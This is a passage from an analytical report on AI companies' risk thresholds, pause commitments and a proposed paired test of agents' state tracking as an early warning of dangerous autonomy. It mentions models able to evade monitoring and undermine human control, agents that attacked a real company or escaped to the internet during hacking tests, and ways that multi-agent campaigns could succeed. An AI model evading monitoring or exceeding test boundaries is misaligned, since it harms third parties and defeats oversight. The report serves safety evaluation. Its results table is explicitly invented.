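As a result, greater autonomy doesn't trigger any safeguards by itself. If a model reaches a High or Critical level in one of the other categories, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, whatever the model's long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, does include sustained work in its risk tiers. In the highest tier for loss of control, a model surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, works autonomously for extended periods and can evade monitoring. Excellent state tracking alone would not place a model in this tier. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

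The EU code covers the same four risks as OpenAI's document: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities companies should consider, but lets each company define its own risk tiers.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind watch for the automation of AI research. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than, for example, from more computing power. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may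 imminently meet" this threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. It also has exploratory levels for models that understand their situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control.

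None of these thresholds measures state tracking separately. Most depend on it, since an agent could hardly replace a research team if it kept losing track of its experiments. But if a model falls short of a threshold, the result doesn't show whether the model was limited by tracking, skill or judgement, or how soon it might overcome that limit.

An earlier Anthropic policy came closer to setting a threshold for task length. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more closely and speed up preparations, but would not automatically have to strengthen its safeguards.

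In hindsight, the checkpoint was reasonably placed but gave less warning than it might seem to. METR's 50% time horizon was just over two hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and over eight hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Leading models crossed the whole two-to-eight-hour range in about six months. The checkpoint also measured overall performance on software tasks, so it couldn't show how much of the improvement came from better state tracking.

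### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

A threshold is useful only if somebody acts on it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company now allows itself more flexible responses. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

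OpenAI did slow down six months later. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this only the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert assessments.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It estimates monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the activity it covers. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

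This is fairly good evidence that thresholds can change what a company does, although OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence that thresholds give early warning, because OpenAI had already trained a version of Astra when the tests gave cause for alarm, and its agents had attacked a real company the month before.

OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are better designed. By the time a model reaches the High level, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the Critical level will require. It would make sense to use a state-tracking threshold in a similar way, as a reason to prepare before a model reaches a more dangerous threshold. For example, a company could agree that once a model passes a certain tracking score, it will test the model in its best available harness and have monitoring of whole runs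 ready.

### Running the same task twice

A tester could measure state tracking by running the same long task under two conditions, once with the agent's own records and once with a correct summary of the world state supplied at every stage. The tracking score would be the difference between the two success rates.

Here are invented results for two successive models:

| | Own records | Correct summaries | Difference |
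|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Newer model | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

When the models rely on their own records, the newer one succeeds four and a half times as often as the older one. When both are given correct summaries, the newer model does only slightly better, so most of the improvement must have come from better tracking. The newer model now does nearly as well with its own records as with correct summaries, and most of its remaining failures come from skill or judgement.

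The older model's 50% is the early warning. An ordinary test would report only the 10%, which looks fairly safe. The second run shows that this model already has the skill and judgement to succeed half the time, so a better harness might make it dangerous without further training. If the tester waits for the gap to close, the warning comes too late, because by then the newer model succeeds 45% of the time on its own.

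Testers should publish both success rates, because the difference between them can mislead on its own. Suppose a much weaker model succeeds in 1% of runs with its own records and 4% with correct summaries. The gap is only 3 points, but the model's tracking is about as bad as the older model's in the table, since correct summaries multiply both models' success rates by four or five.

Writing a fair summary is the hardest part of the test. In a cyber range, the tester controls the network, so a program can list which computers the agent controls and which passwords work. But a summary that also revealed which accounts the defenders were watching would give the agent information it could not have got from careful tracking. And if the tester lists only the three facts that matter for the next step, the agent gets help with judgement as well as tracking.

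Testers could give the agent several kinds of summary. The first could contain every fact the agent has seen that is still true, without highlighting any of them. If that helps, the agent has been forgetting facts or failing to use them. A second could add changes that the agent could have discovered by checking. Any further improvement would show how much not checking had hurt the agent's performance. Testers would also need a control, such as the agent's own notes reformatted to the same length, because a tidy summary may help even if it contains nothing new.

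The test also needs many runs. With ten runs in each condition, the number AISI often uses on its ranges, the 95% margin of error on the older model's 40-point gap is about 36 points, so the gap would just be detectable. For the newer model's 10-point gap, the margin would be 44 points, far too wide to detect it. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 760 runs in each condition. At $85 a run, the cost of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, both conditions together would cost about $130,000. A large AI company can easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for most outside testers.

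### What the paired test would miss

A model's test results can soon become outdated. Users can give the model a better harness. PoS, the harness that keeps a checked record of the agent's beliefs, raised one model's success on household tasks from 63% to 89% without changing the model. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. The run with correct summaries partly accounts for better harnesses, since it approximates one with perfect tracking, but it doesn't account for harnesses that also improve skill, for instance by adding better hacking tools. The developer may also change the model. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the version AISI first tested.

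A team of agents may also succeed where each agent alone would lose track. Cotra describes how, on large software projects, manager agents could divide up the work and other agents could each do one piece, with all of them keeping records good enough that no single agent has to track the whole project. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects benefit from an intuitive sense of the bigger picture that formal records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But she thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for many projects, since agents can do far more record-keeping than people have patience for.

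Harmful campaigns may be easier to divide among agents than software projects are. Thirty intrusions into unrelated companies need little coordination, so thirty agents could each keep track of one. A tester can account for this by testing the whole team of agents together, but has to guess which kinds of team an attacker would build.

Larger budgets create a similar problem, because an attacker who can run an agent many times may succeed despite a large tracking gap. An agent that succeeds in only 10% of runs has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts, unless its failures alert the defenders.

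Some harms need only short runs. The middle tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's governance framework covers "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns, and an agent in a short campaign has much less to keep track of. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold is whether a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The novice does the work and keeps track of it, so a state-tracking score would give no warning of this danger.

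### A composite score or a direct test?

Because state tracking is only one of the abilities an agent needs, some researchers prefer to watch a composite score from many tests. A composite is harder to game than a single test and remains useful when some of its tests saturate. METR used one, an internal version of Epoch's index, to assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved, the score rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. She concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold.

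The evidence behind this is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measure is also retrospective, covering a year of progress. OpenAI's framework includes a comparable measure, a much faster rate of model improvement, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator. The framework's leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists.

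A composite score can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 for skill, 0.9 for judgement and 0.1 for state tracking, while another scores 0.6 for all three. The first has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60. But if an operation needs all three abilities, as in the toy model, the first agent succeeds 8% of the time and the second 22%. An improved harness could very quickly make the first agent the more dangerous one, and nobody could foresee this from its average. A composite score for dangerous autonomy should therefore be published with its component scores.

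The choice of tasks and reliability level can decide whether a model is above or below a threshold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will complete half of the easy-to-check software tasks that need few new ideas and would take a person years or even decades. For a 90% success rate, the predicted task length is hours or days.

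The alternative is to test agents directly on dangerous tasks. If an agent takes over a well-defended test network, nobody has to infer from its tracking score whether it could attack one. A direct test also covers abilities that the designers of a composite may not have thought of. OpenAI based its decisions about Astra on evaluations of this kind, and AISI does the same for its warnings to British organisations.

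Direct tests also have drawbacks. Several of the accidents in 2026 happened during hacking tests, when agents reached the real internet. A failed attempt is weak evidence of safety, because the model might succeed with more tokens or a better harness. A success shows that the dangerous ability already exists. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so Sol's success rate gave no warning of Astra's.

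Running the dangerous task both with and without correct summaries could sometimes provide that warning. If GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded with the summaries, AISI would have known that only poor tracking had caused its failure without them. However, AISI's description of the newer models emphasises better experiments and better tools, so the summaries might well have made no difference. Partial progress can also give some warning. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average, and Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all about two months after Opus 4.6 was released.
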